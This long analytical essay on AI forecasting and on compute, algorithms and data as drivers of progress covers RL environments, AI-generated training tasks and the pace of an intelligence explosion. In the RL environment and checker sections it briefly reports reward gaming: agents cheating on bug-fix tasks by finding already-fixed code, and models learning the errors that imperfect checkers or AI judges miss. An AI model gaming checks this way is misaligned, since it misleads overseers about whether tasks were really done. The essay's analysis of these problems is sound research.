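Outdated information also caused some of the errors. AI Digest told its readers that the three companies earned $4.7 billion a year, a figure that used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December, the true total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the outdated figure. The same growth from the correct figure would have given about $22 billion, which would have removed around 40% of the error. The rest of the error arose because revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year, which few people expected.

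Something similar happened with the 80% time horizon. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview two weeks before the LEAP survey opened, but METR had not yet published a measurement of it, so forecasters started from 1.5 hours instead of 3.1. Applying the experts' growth factor to 3.1 hours gives about seven hours, twice what they predicted.

### How far to correct the next forecast

Past errors are an obvious reason to expect faster progress than forecasters currently predict, but it's much harder to say how much faster. The LEAP experts' FrontierMath forecast was more than four years too late, while events in *AI 2027* have taken 1.1 to 1.4 times as long as predicted. Correcting one group's forecasts for the other's error would make them worse.

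The number of wrong forecasts also overstates the evidence, because the four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament were closely related. The same advances in language models raised scores on all of them, so the superforecasters' bad miss is closer to one mistake than to four. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' probabilities a chance of one in 500. If the outcomes were as closely linked as possible, the superforecasters' probabilities would allow a chance of up to 2.3%.

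Most of the questions were also about benchmarks, and companies can train models for the skills a benchmark tests. Epoch AI notes that some staff at AI companies work on raising SWE-bench scores. Even RE-Bench, which METR built to measure progress in AI research, has clear goals and quick feedback, unlike research on a program with millions of lines of code. A forecaster who raised their expectations of AI because of these results might predict next year's benchmark scores correctly but still overestimate AI's judgement or its ability to learn a new job.

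Forecasters change their methods too. Todd says that forecasts made at the end of 2025, after forecasters had corrected the first two mistakes, were more accurate. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters on the LEAP panel raised their estimates of AI's impact about twice as much as experts did. Correcting forecasts that have already been corrected could easily make them overestimate the pace of progress.

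Lifland's forecasts show how large these changes can be. In August 2026, Lifland's median forecast for an Automated Coder was January 2030. By November, Lifland expected a Superhuman AI Researcher, a more demanding milestone, during 2027. Lifland and colleagues called the acceleration behind that change "very unexpected". An expert's past errors give little help in choosing an exact correction when one new report can move their dates by more than two years.

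Widening a forecast's range of outcomes is easier to justify than choosing a particular new date. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who ran a public quiz on the future of AI, found that most participants were overconfident. Moving the centre of a forecast earlier doesn't correct overconfidence if the range stays just as narrow.

### Jobs and economic growth

Forecasts that AI would have little effect on employment and economic growth have held up better. Todd, like most forecasters, expected no large effect on either by late 2026, and there has been none. Use of AI at work grew somewhat faster than expected. Most forecasters thought AI would assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. The starting share is uncertain, however. LEAP told its panel that it was 2% in November 2024, but a later version of the same research put it between 1.6% and 6.6%.

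Mittal, Ceppas de Castro and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected AI to be much more capable by 2030, but expected annual economic growth of only 2.5% and a small fall in the share of people working or looking for work, in line with an ageing population.

Forecasts of employment and output are easier to get right over a year or two, because both normally change slowly. In the 2022 tournament, an algorithm that predicted no change did better than individual forecasters. AI companies' revenue is the main economic quantity that has changed quickly, and forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but it had passed $100 billion by July.

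AI revenue is only about a third of 1% of the US economy, so forecasters could be badly wrong about it without being noticeably wrong about economic growth. If it tripled in each of the next two years, it would reach $900 billion, or about 3% of the economy. A mistake in forecasting AI revenue could then make growth forecasts noticeably wrong too.

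## Whether recent gains came from compute, algorithms or data

Forecasters who underestimated AI progress need to know what caused it before they can judge whether it will last until 2028. Progress from larger training runs would slow if chips ran short, while progress from new methods depends on research, and progress from better data depends on the people and companies that supply it. Developers usually changed all three at once and published little about any of them, so researchers have had to estimate indirectly how much each contributed.

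### How researchers estimate algorithmic progress

The usual method is to estimate how much training compute contributed and to count the rest as algorithmic progress. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the December 2025 paper behind Epoch's index, Anson Ho and colleagues assume that

C = k × ln F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of everything else. To find k, they compare models that a developer trained with the same algorithms and data but different amounts of compute. They had enough figures for only three such families, all from Meta's Llama series, which give an average k of 0.168. They then calculate b for leading models and find that it rose by 0.297 a year, on a scale where GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. To get the same gain from compute alone, a developer would have to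 multiply its compute by

e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 5.9

Their central estimate is therefore that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year.

That figure includes gains from better data, because a developer that only replaced its training text would also raise b.

The estimate is also very rough. The Llama 2 models alone give an estimate of fourfold a year, the Llama 3.1 models give twentyfold, and the full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues leave out distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a stronger model, because their compute totals would not include the compute used for the stronger model. They also assume that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs.

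Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports other estimates of efficiency gains, ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Some researchers pick a level of capability and track how little compute successive models needed to reach it. Because there are only a handful of models at each level, this method has occasionally given absurd results, such as 30,000-fold a year. The essay's best guess, including RL and other later training, is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. But at tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, and their designs don't look different enough to explain a gain that large.

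Leading models gained 0.55 units of capability a year in Ho and colleagues' data. Algorithmic progress accounted for a little over half of that gain, and compute accounted for the rest. *My picture of the present in AI* puts the algorithmic share higher, at perhaps 60% or 80%.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed

Outsiders got much better information on 4 December 2026, when Anthropic's chief science officer published the pretraining loss of the company's models, meaning their average error in predicting text, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish,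 another of the company's founders, said outsiders had generally overestimated how much computation the models took to train.

backslashN (2026) says in *backslashN's Shortform* that the total includes RL, but a reader replied that "most" leaves room for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. The ceiling also doesn't show how fast Anthropic's training runs grew, since they could have become several times larger each year and still stayed below it.

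Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use a lot of it. A company with twice as many chips could test twice as many ideas, then train a fairly small model using the best ones. Under the usual calculation, the improvement would count as algorithmic progress, although the company needed the extra chips to find it.

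The loss figures help separate pretraining gains from later ones. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese report on Kaplan's article, gives them alongside scores on AECI, Anthropic's capabilities index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
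| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Each company measured loss on its own data, so the Claude and OpenAI losses are not comparable. Within OpenAI, o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. That is about a year and a half of progress at Anthropic's pace before October 2025, and nearly all of it came after pretraining. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and improved them for 18 months through RL and other later training. The timing also fits, since Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best index score grew 90% faster from April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared.

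Crediting reinforcement learning (RL) for recent gains does not settle whether they came from compute, algorithms or data, because RL is a training method that also depends on a lot of compute and on specially built tasks.

Pretraining then improved much faster in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Anthropic's fell from 0.279 in February 2025 to 0.250 in April 2026, and to 0.225 in a model it had trained by November but not released. Growth in capability scores did not speed up nearly as much.

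Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that other methods mostly make use of intelligence that comes from pretraining. GPT-4.5 is some evidence against this view, since it had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Still, reinforcement learning only works on tasks at which the model sometimes succeeds, so better pretraining probably makes later training more productive.

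Kaplan's disclosure is good evidence that the size of single training runs matters less than outsiders believed. It is much weaker evidence about algorithms and data, because either can lower a model's loss.

### Improvements that need large training runs

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace gains in efficiency to particular inventions. An earlier study had estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from a small modern model, alone and in combination, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the changes they tested made the model only 7.9 times more efficient than an LSTM, the main design before the Transformer. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7 times.

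They found most of the missing improvement by training larger models. At a modest level of accuracy, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer, but at a higher level it needed 29 times as much. The advantage grows because the Transformer's error falls faster as compute increases. If the old design's avoidable error is proportional to F^(−a) and the new one's to F^(−c), the new design's advantage in compute is proportional to

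F^(c/a − 1)

If c exceeds a by 0.25, for example, making training runs 1,000 times larger multiplies the advantage by 1,000^0.25, or about 5.6. Measured efficiency can therefore keep rising as training runs grow, even if nobody invents anything else.

Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain when they extrapolated to the compute of 2023. Measured in logarithms, 88% of it came from the Transformer and Chinchilla's rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data. Chinchilla's rule replaced one that Kaplan and colleagues had proposed in 2020. If this pattern continues, a shortage of chips would also slow algorithmic progress, and researchers might overlook good ideas because they look unimpressive in small tests.

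The extrapolation is risky because the Transformers in the experiments had at most 29 million parameters. Epoch AI points out that results from such small runs may not hold at 100,000 times the compute. The experiments also did not test changes in training data, RL or any technique invented after 2023.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but suggests another explanation. Researchers may have developed methods that favour large training runs because they expected the runs to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, researchers could look for methods that work at a fixed size.

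Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that growth in compute probably inflates recent estimates of efficiency gains only slightly, because companies compare each model with the previous year's methods, not those of 2012. In Davidson's invented example, a company trains its 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match that model, so efficiency rose 3.3-fold. At the 2025 scale of 10²⁵ operations, the new methods give a 2.5-fold gain. Growth in compute inflated the estimate, but most of the gain would have happened without it. Davidson wants companies to publish the real numbers.

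### The case that most of the progress came from data

*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) argues that few changes to algorithms since about 2022 had a large effect, apart from RL on checkable tasks and a stage of training between pretraining and RL. Its main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has nearly the same design and training set-up as Meta's older Llama 2 but is vastly better. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 saw huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, chosen to teach the skills that people test. Llama 2 probably knows more about obscure web content, such as old forum posts, which the tests don't cover.

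AI companies' spending also suggests that data matters to them. Millidge estimated in August 2025 that the data suppliers Scale AI and Surge were each earning about $1 billion a year, mostly from large AI developers. But Millidge acknowledged presenting little detailed evidence, and thought new algorithms were starting to contribute more. The essay proposed testing this directly by training old and new designs on old and new data to see which change helped more.

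Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a small version of this test. They took a published model recipe and a public collection of text for each of several years from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With 10¹⁹ operations, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes 3.7 times.

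The gains from new recipes and new data overlap, so multiplying them overstates the total. Moving from the 2019 recipe and data to the 2025 versions of both improved efficiency by 1.57 times a year. Over six years that is about 15-fold, far less than the 44-fold from multiplying the separate gains of 12 for data and 3.7 for recipes. The split also depends on which is counted first. If data is counted first, it accounts for the full 12-fold and new recipes add only about 1.25-fold. If recipes are counted first, they account for 3.7-fold and new data adds about fourfold. Data contributes more in either case, but its lead could be anywhere from very large to slight.

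The experiment also used ten million times less compute than a run of 10²⁶ operations. Patel and Han think careful filtering may help small models most. A large model has the capacity to learn from mediocre text, and overly strict filtering would leave so little text that the model would have to train on the same pages dozens of times. Gundlach and colleagues cite another comparison that used 10 to 1,000 times as much compute as the experiment. It found most older web collections within a factor of three of one another, although its creators claimed a tenfold gain for their own new collection.

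Model improvements may help more than the experiment could measure, because many of them make very large training runs possible. For example, a method that stops training from breaking down on 100,000 chips doesn't help a small run. Patel and Han also left out RL, synthetic data and the work of paid experts, so they tested only part of what Millidge means by data.

Millidge took the need for so much expert material as a reason to expect human-level AI somewhat later. People who accept most of Millidge's argument often reply that progress from data is still progress. They argue that companies have built a system for finding valuable skills their models lack, making tasks that teach those skills and adding the tasks to the next training run. In their view, this might automate most jobs within a decade or so even if models never learn as efficiently as people, and AI is already starting to automate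 the system itself. Which side is right depends largely on what it would cost to do for every major occupation what companies have done for programming, and nobody has published a good estimate.

### How quickly open-weight models catch up

Patel also points to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, as evidence that data produced much of the recent progress. *The data black hole at the center of AI*, from June 2026, cites an Epoch AI estimate that these models were only about four months behind the best closed ones. Competitors can collect a leading model's answers through its public interface and train on them, but they can't see its architecture or training tricks. If those tricks had produced most of the progress, Patel argues, catching up should have been harder.

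Open-weight models are still only months behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores on 3 December that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months, which suggests that open-weight models may catch up more easily on general benchmarks than on some kinds of difficult work.

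Distillation can save a lot of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute that had gone into the original model. But that only shows that data can be used to copy an existing ability with little compute. AlphaZero learned chess by spending compute on games against itself. A smaller program could have learned much of that skill from records of those games alone, even though compute and a good algorithm had produced it.

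Followers also have other ways to catch up. Epoch AI notes that other companies may find an innovation easy to reproduce, and developers such as DeepSeek publish many of their methods. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes how improvements in hardware, algorithms and data that spread across the field also help smaller developers, though secrecy could slow this. Reuters reported in November 2026 that a US official had called distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Compute also matters to Chinese developers. The Business Times reports that Moonshot, which develops Kimi, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres.

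Cases where companies keep their best models to themselves would test Patel's claim better, since outsiders can't distil a model they can't use. Anthropic's strongest unreleased model scored 186.3 on AECI in November, 6.9 points above Fable 5.2. At the recent pace of 29 points a year, that is a lead of almost three months, so the best open-weight model was perhaps six months behind Anthropic's unreleased model. If followers catch up mainly through distillation, a longer internal lead should lengthen their total lag by about as much, but it should matter less if they rely mostly on their own research.

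### How fast computing capacity is growing

Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. At the current rate, the computing power sold per quarter would be about six times as large in late 2028 as in late 2026.

Gundlach and colleagues use a growth rate of 4.1-fold a year for the training compute of notable models. Training runs can grow faster than chip sales if the leading companies buy a larger share of the chips or shift some from serving customers to training, but they can't do either indefinitely.

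A shortage of money could slow the growth of compute before 2028. Anthropic's spending on compute had been growing about fourfold a year when it reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Two more years at that rate would bring it to about $160 billion a quarter, over nine times the company's third-quarter revenue, which Fortune put at $17 billion. Revenue could keep up, since it grew about 47% from the previous quarter, equivalent to 4.7-fold a year. But it had grown about 144% the quarter before, and another slowdown of that size would leave too little money to sustain the growth in spending.

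Physical shortages could have the same effect. AI data centres have made memory chips scarce, and the market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and advance AI orders already take up about half of available capacity. Power may be harder to add quickly. Epoch estimates that the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026 had 946 megawatts of computing equipment, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. More efficient chips will help, but a site several times larger would still need new power plants and connections.

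### What each answer implies for 2028

Ho and colleagues' equation gives a rough idea of how much a chip shortage would matter. They found that time horizons rise in proportion to e^(3.69 × C). If training compute grows by a factor g each year and b rises by s, the horizon grows over two years by a factor of

e^(2 × 3.69 × (0.168 × ln g + s))

The table compares two assumptions about s. The first is that b rises by 0.297 a year however fast compute grows. The second is that 88% of that rise depends on growing compute, as in Gundlach and colleagues' account of the years to 2023, and that this portion shrinks in proportion to ln g.

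| Yearly growth in training compute | Two-year growth in horizon if other gains are independent of compute | Two-year growth if 88% of them depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1-fold | 51-fold | 51-fold |
| 2.5-fold | 28-fold | 14-fold |
| None | 9-fold | 1.3-fold |

The first row is close to the 48-fold growth implied by METR's doubling time of 4.3 months. Slowing compute growth to the growth rate of chip sales removes about one doubling over two years if other gains are independent of compute, and about two if most of them depend on it. Either way, growth would be noticeably slower but still at least as fast as METR's trend since 2019. A complete halt in compute growth would matter far more, and the two assumptions would then give almost opposite forecasts. The numbers are only a guide, because k comes from three families of old Llama models and might be quite different for systems trained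 mainly with RL.

The middle column looks closer to the truth for the next two years. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in one training run, and Davidson's argument suggests that most year-to-year gains would continue even if training runs stopped growing. The past year's gains came without much growth in training compute, which Epoch AI thinks is easier to explain by better data than by algorithms that need larger runs. But a chip shortage would also leave researchers with less compute for experiments, an effect the table leaves out. Anyone who thinks scale matters most therefore has reason to watch chip sales, memory supplies, new power connections and how companies divide their chips between research and customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a first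 snapshot of that division.

If data matters most, spending on experts and RL environments is a better guide to future progress. OpenAI and Anthropic already spend billions of dollars on data, according to Epoch AI, and the subjects they pay for should indicate where their models will improve next. Filtering the web more carefully will bring smaller and smaller gains, since the datasets that Patel and Han tested are mostly different selections from the same pages. A chip shortage would then slow progress less than a shortage of people who can write good tasks, unless AI systems can write those tasks.

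## Whether AI can produce the training data it lacks

A shortage of training data would limit AI systems much less in 2028 if AI companies could relieve it quickly. They can buy more expert work and better RL environments, have AI systems write and check the data, or find learning algorithms that need less data. Companies already spend billions of dollars on experts, and researchers published many experiments with AI-written tasks during 2026. Nobody has announced an algorithm that learns a new job from as little data as a person needs.

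### Buying expert work and environments

For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in early 2026 who build RL environments or use them at AI companies. Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000, but an especially complex software task could cost $20,000. A simple copy of a website for agents to practise on cost about $20,000, and a good replica of a complicated product like Slack could cost $300,000.

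Tasks cost $200 to $2,000 each, so a billion dollars buys between 500,000 and five million. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than a billion dollars on environments within a year. By the third quarter of 2026, You estimates, the company was spending close to $40 billion a year on compute, so it could afford many more tasks. Cheap tasks can cost more overall if they are badly made. Mechanize estimates that training on one task uses about $2,400 of compute, so a bad $200 task can waste twelve times its price in compute.

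Expert time is harder to expand. A civil rights attorney can earn $400 an hour for this work, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Mercor, one of the largest suppliers of such work, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from AI developers, according to 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026). By June, its revenue had reached an annual rate of $2 billion. About two thirds of revenue goes to the experts.

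Forethought cites reports that OpenAI paid former bankers around $150 an hour. If that were the average, Mercor's experts would supply about nine million hours of work a year. Reed guessed that building today's coding systems without the internet would take tens of billions of hours, which would take Mercor's experts more than a thousand years. Companies need far fewer hours than that, because a model learns much more from a demonstration made for it than from an average web page. But they can't buy the equivalent of the internet for every occupation.

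Barber and Denain's interviewees found experts easier to recruit than to manage. Companies worry that contractors will use a language model to write their answers. Many copies of websites are too buggy to be useful. Some tasks also reward cheating, for example when an agent asked to fix a bug can look up a later version of the program in which it is already fixed.

Buyers of training data have become stricter. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that AI developers now run experiments to see whether purchased data improves their models, and blacklist suppliers whose data is poor. It adds that OpenAI has stopped using SWE-bench Verified, and that 59.4% of the 138 benchmark problems checked had substantial faults. Suppliers are changing too. In July 2026, Mercor bought Deeptune, a start-up that builds training environments for AI agents (Riley, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments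 for AI agents*, 2026).

### The claim that better environments would bring a sudden jump

In 2025, some people expected AI progress to rise well above its trend once companies had better RL environments. They argued that companies had greatly increased the compute they used for RL but had wasted much of it on poor environments, because good ones were hard to get quickly.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued against this in Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* in September 2025. Greenblatt expected better environments to contribute a lot, but thought they had already done so since late 2024. In Greenblatt's view, a steady trend is the sum of many improvements, each of which looks enormous to the people working on it, and the trend would flatten if no new ones were in sight. A promising new improvement is therefore a reason to expect the trend to continue,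 but only a weak reason to expect faster progress.

One objection was that companies had only just begun to take environments seriously. Greenblatt replied that the extra effort would be diverted from other work that was nearly as productive, so the net gain would be modest. Another objection was that companies had been making serious mistakes in their largest training runs and would soon stop. Greenblatt thought fixing them could hardly be worth more than a fourfold increase in effective compute, or about half a year of progress.

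Greenblatt did not rule out a jump, and counted perhaps two advances in about 20 years that had clearly broken the trend: the first large neural networks for recognising images, and large-scale pretraining. If such breakthroughs arrive at random about once a decade, the chance of at least one in two years is

1 − e^(−2/10) ≈ 18%

Greenblatt was also sympathetic to rates of one in 20 years and one in seven, which give 10% and 25%.

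Progress since then has been somewhat faster than the trend, without a single large jump. If GPT-5's revised time horizon of 214 minutes had doubled every 135 days, the rate Greenblatt measured for 2025, it would have reached about 27 hours by September 2026. GPT-6 Astra's horizon was about 40 hours, roughly two and a half months ahead of the trend, although METR used different tasks for the two measurements. Several models contributed to the gain, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

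By April 2026, Greenblatt had concluded that AI progress was faster than expected. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raises Greenblatt's estimate of the chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little under 30%. Greenblatt had been most clearly wrong about software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need no new ideas. Greenblatt had expected time horizons on these tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's suite, but now thought they were about 20 times as long. An agent can write its own tests for such a task, then correct its work until the tests pass.

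This evidence doesn't show how much environments contributed, because pretraining also improved much faster in 2026, and METR credits AI's help with research for most of the acceleration at Anthropic. So Greenblatt could have been right about environments and still have underestimated overall progress.

### How a checker produces better data than the model's average attempt

A program that recognises correct answers lets a model produce data far better than its usual work. Suppose a developer has 1,000 software bugs, each with tests that pass only once the bug is fixed, and a model that succeeds on 2% of its attempts. The developer runs 128 attempts at each bug. The chance that the model fixes a particular bug at least once is

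1 − 0.98^128 ≈ 92%

The 128,000 attempts contain about 2,560 successful repairs, covering roughly 925 of the bugs. The developer keeps only the successful repairs, so every example in the new data passes the tests even though most of the model's attempts fail.

Training on the successful repairs makes the model more likely to use similar approaches. If the success rate rises to 10%, the same number of attempts yields about 12,800 repairs, and the model starts to fix some bugs it had never fixed before. The developer can then remove the easy bugs and add harder ones. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a model to succeed on at least 2% to 3% of attempts at a task, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One interviewee suggested dropping a task when the success rate reached about 70%.

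Generating training examples with AI can be cheaper than hiring an expert to write them. Greenblatt estimated in 2025 that one long attempt at a hard software task might cost $0.10 to $1 in compute. At a 2% success rate, each successful example would cost $5 to $50.

### Tasks without a reliable checker

The method gets much worse when the checker makes mistakes. Suppose it accepts every correct attempt but also wrongly accepts a fraction f of the failures. If the model's success rate is p, the share of accepted attempts that are really correct is

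p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

| Model's success rate | 1% of failures accepted | 5% of failures accepted | 20% of failures accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 67% correct | 29% correct | 9% correct |
| 10% | 92% correct | 69% correct | 36% correct |
| 50% | 99% correct | 95% correct | 83% correct |

A checker that accepts one in 20 failed attempts is good enough for tasks the model can do half the time. On tasks it rarely gets right, most of the attempts the same checker accepts are wrong. RL makes the problem worse because it reinforces whatever the checker accepts, which teaches the model to make the mistakes the checker misses.

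For much professional work, no such program exists. Besiroglu and colleagues give the example of a lawyer, who has to construct convincing arguments, put information in context and win in court. A simple script can't score any of these. Developers can instead have another model judge the work. *CARE-RL* (2026) describes recent methods that grade the work against a rubric and use the scores for RL.

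*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares the two scoring methods by training small language models on different kinds of prompts with either a verifier, which checks answers, or a reward model, which estimates how good they are. On open-ended tasks, gains from the verifier levelled off whatever the training prompts were, while gains from the reward model grew as the prompts became more open-ended. On mathematics and code, training on chat prompts with the reward model worked almost as well as training on mathematics with the verifier.

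More practice on mathematics therefore may not improve open-ended work much, but better judges might improve both. The experiment tested single answers, not long tasks, and AI judges scored the open-ended results. A model that has learned to score well with one AI judge may score well with another without being more useful to a person.

### AI systems that write their own tasks

An AI system can often create a task that it cannot yet solve. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a method called CLI-Gym, in which agents deliberately break working computer systems. Repairing them may be difficult, but the developer already knows what a working system looks like. In another method, Scale-SWE, separate agents build the environment, write the tests and describe the problem.

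Writing tasks this way takes very little compute. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) compares four methods, each of which used between 2.27 million and 2.88 million tokens to produce 100 verified environments for command-line agents. If tokens cost $15 per million, each environment would cost less than 50 cents, not counting the cost of running it, while most human-built tasks cost at least $200. The method also adjusts difficulty, and can write easier versions of tasks the model can't yet do. But it starts from existing verified tasks, which people or other systems have to supply.

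*Skill2Env* (2026) adds a filter like the one in the bug example. It makes a task harder if the score on it is above 0.7, then has a separate teacher model attempt the finished tasks and keeps 1,500 attempts that score above 0.9 for training. Using a teacher makes good examples easier to get, but the experiment therefore doesn't show that a leading model could improve itself without one.

Cheap tasks will not help if they are faulty or all alike. Greenblatt notes that it's hard to verify whether a training environment is reasonable, and is unsure how much harm flawed ones do. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI, concludes that individual environments cannot meet the need for large-scale, diverse and reliable experience. According to Forethought, AI-generated data is often less effective for training than human data, and using it alone often works less well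 than using a mix of the two.

Greenblatt guessed in 2025 that engineers take a few days to build a high-quality training environment of a new kind. To build one mostly alone, an AI system would need an 80% time horizon of at least 24 hours, which Greenblatt expected in about three years. Starting from about three hours in September 2026, the horizon on METR's tasks would reach 24 hours in October 2027 if it doubles every 4.3 months, or in June 2028 if it doubles every seven months.

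But building environments takes a lot of judgement and may be more like the work that OpenAI's staff delegate, on which the 80% horizon was only 12 minutes. Reaching 24 hours from there would take about 30 months even at the faster rate, longer than the two-year window. In any case, Greenblatt does not expect a sudden change when AI crosses some threshold, because AI systems can already help people build environments and should gradually take over more of the work.

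### How far RL skills transfer

Companies would need much less new data if practice at one task improved a model at many others. In experiments in 2026, it sometimes did, particularly when the tasks were similar.

*CrossEnv* (2026) trained three small models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, on synthetic tasks that each involve several software environments. All three improved on new combinations of environments they had trained on. The training tasks needed at most 14 tool uses, but the two larger models kept improving on tasks that needed 16 to 18 or 24 to 28. Late in training, the smallest model got worse on these longer tasks.

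Transfer between subjects is less even. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), training on mathematics improved results in every other subject tested, by as much as 25.9 points on general reasoning. Training on other subjects either left mathematics results unchanged or lowered them, by 4 points in the case of writing database queries. These figures are for statistically guaranteed accuracy, which may differ from average accuracy. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees had the opposite impression, that mathematics tasks don't transfer as well to other capabilities.

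Practice can also teach the wrong habits. *Gym-V* (2026) trained models on one of six categories of visual puzzle and tested them on the others. Broad training improved performance on unfamiliar categories, but narrow training sometimes reduced it because the model learned a default strategy that was wrong for other puzzles. In games that take many turns, models improved mostly at the game they had practised, and gains carried over to other games less often and less reliably. This is discouraging for long work tasks, which also take many steps.

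All of these results come from small models or narrow tests, and larger models may transfer skills better. In early 2026, Greenblatt found that leading models could do months of easily checked software work but still often made poor choices when a task required judgement. He thinks judgement comes mostly from pretraining or from RL in the same field, and that pretraining improves perhaps two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole. The faster pretraining progress of 2026 could therefore improve judgement even if skills learned through RL transfer badly.

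### Forethought's view of the next two years

Forethought argues that data limits would slow but not stop a software intelligence explosion. It is much less confident about the period before one could begin, which may take up most or all of the next two years. It grants that a lack of data might significantly delay the automation of AI research if RL skills keep transferring poorly.

Forethought counts an explosion as starting when a company would make about as much progress using only its AI systems as using only its human researchers. It roughly estimates that AI would by then have multiplied research labour tenfold, making software progress about three times as fast and overall AI progress about twice as fast.

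METR estimates that the pace of progress at Anthropic has already roughly doubled, although agents still do badly at open-ended research when they work alone. AI can apparently double the pace well before it can replace researchers. If so, data on research judgement may matter less for the first acceleration than for later, faster ones.

AI companies are also unusually well placed to collect this data. They do AI research themselves, so they can watch where their models fail, have experts demonstrate the missing skill, and build tests for it. A company that wanted to automate surgery or factory management would have to get the same access from somebody else.

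### The human-quality ceiling

Once AI systems do research as well as people, Forethought expects two further data problems. One is the human-quality ceiling, which is the quality of the best data that developers can easily get from human experts and their work. A careful demonstration by a leading researcher and a task that has an AI rebuild complicated existing software are both close to this ceiling.

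So far, developers have improved their training data mostly by bringing it closer to the quality of the best existing human work. They filter out bad web pages, pay better experts and turn good software into training tasks. To exceed that quality, AI systems would have to think for a long time, using a lot of compute, to produce demonstrations better than any they had learned from. They would also have to devise tasks that lead to better software than anybody has written.

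This is harder than copying experts, but Forethought notes that experts can already set problems they can check but not solve. When a model solves one of these, it produces training data beyond what the experts could have written. The bug-fixing example works the same way, since the developer doesn't need to know how to fix the bug.

The ceiling is a problem for forecasts that extrapolate past algorithmic progress. If much of that progress came from better data, some of it came from bringing the data closer to human quality, and the next gains may be harder. Forethought still expects only a single slowdown. In its example, an intelligence explosion would go from human-level to somewhat superhuman AI in four months, and from there to superintelligence in one. If the missing human data made every step 50% longer, the two steps would take six months and a month and a half, so the second would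 still take a quarter as long as the first.

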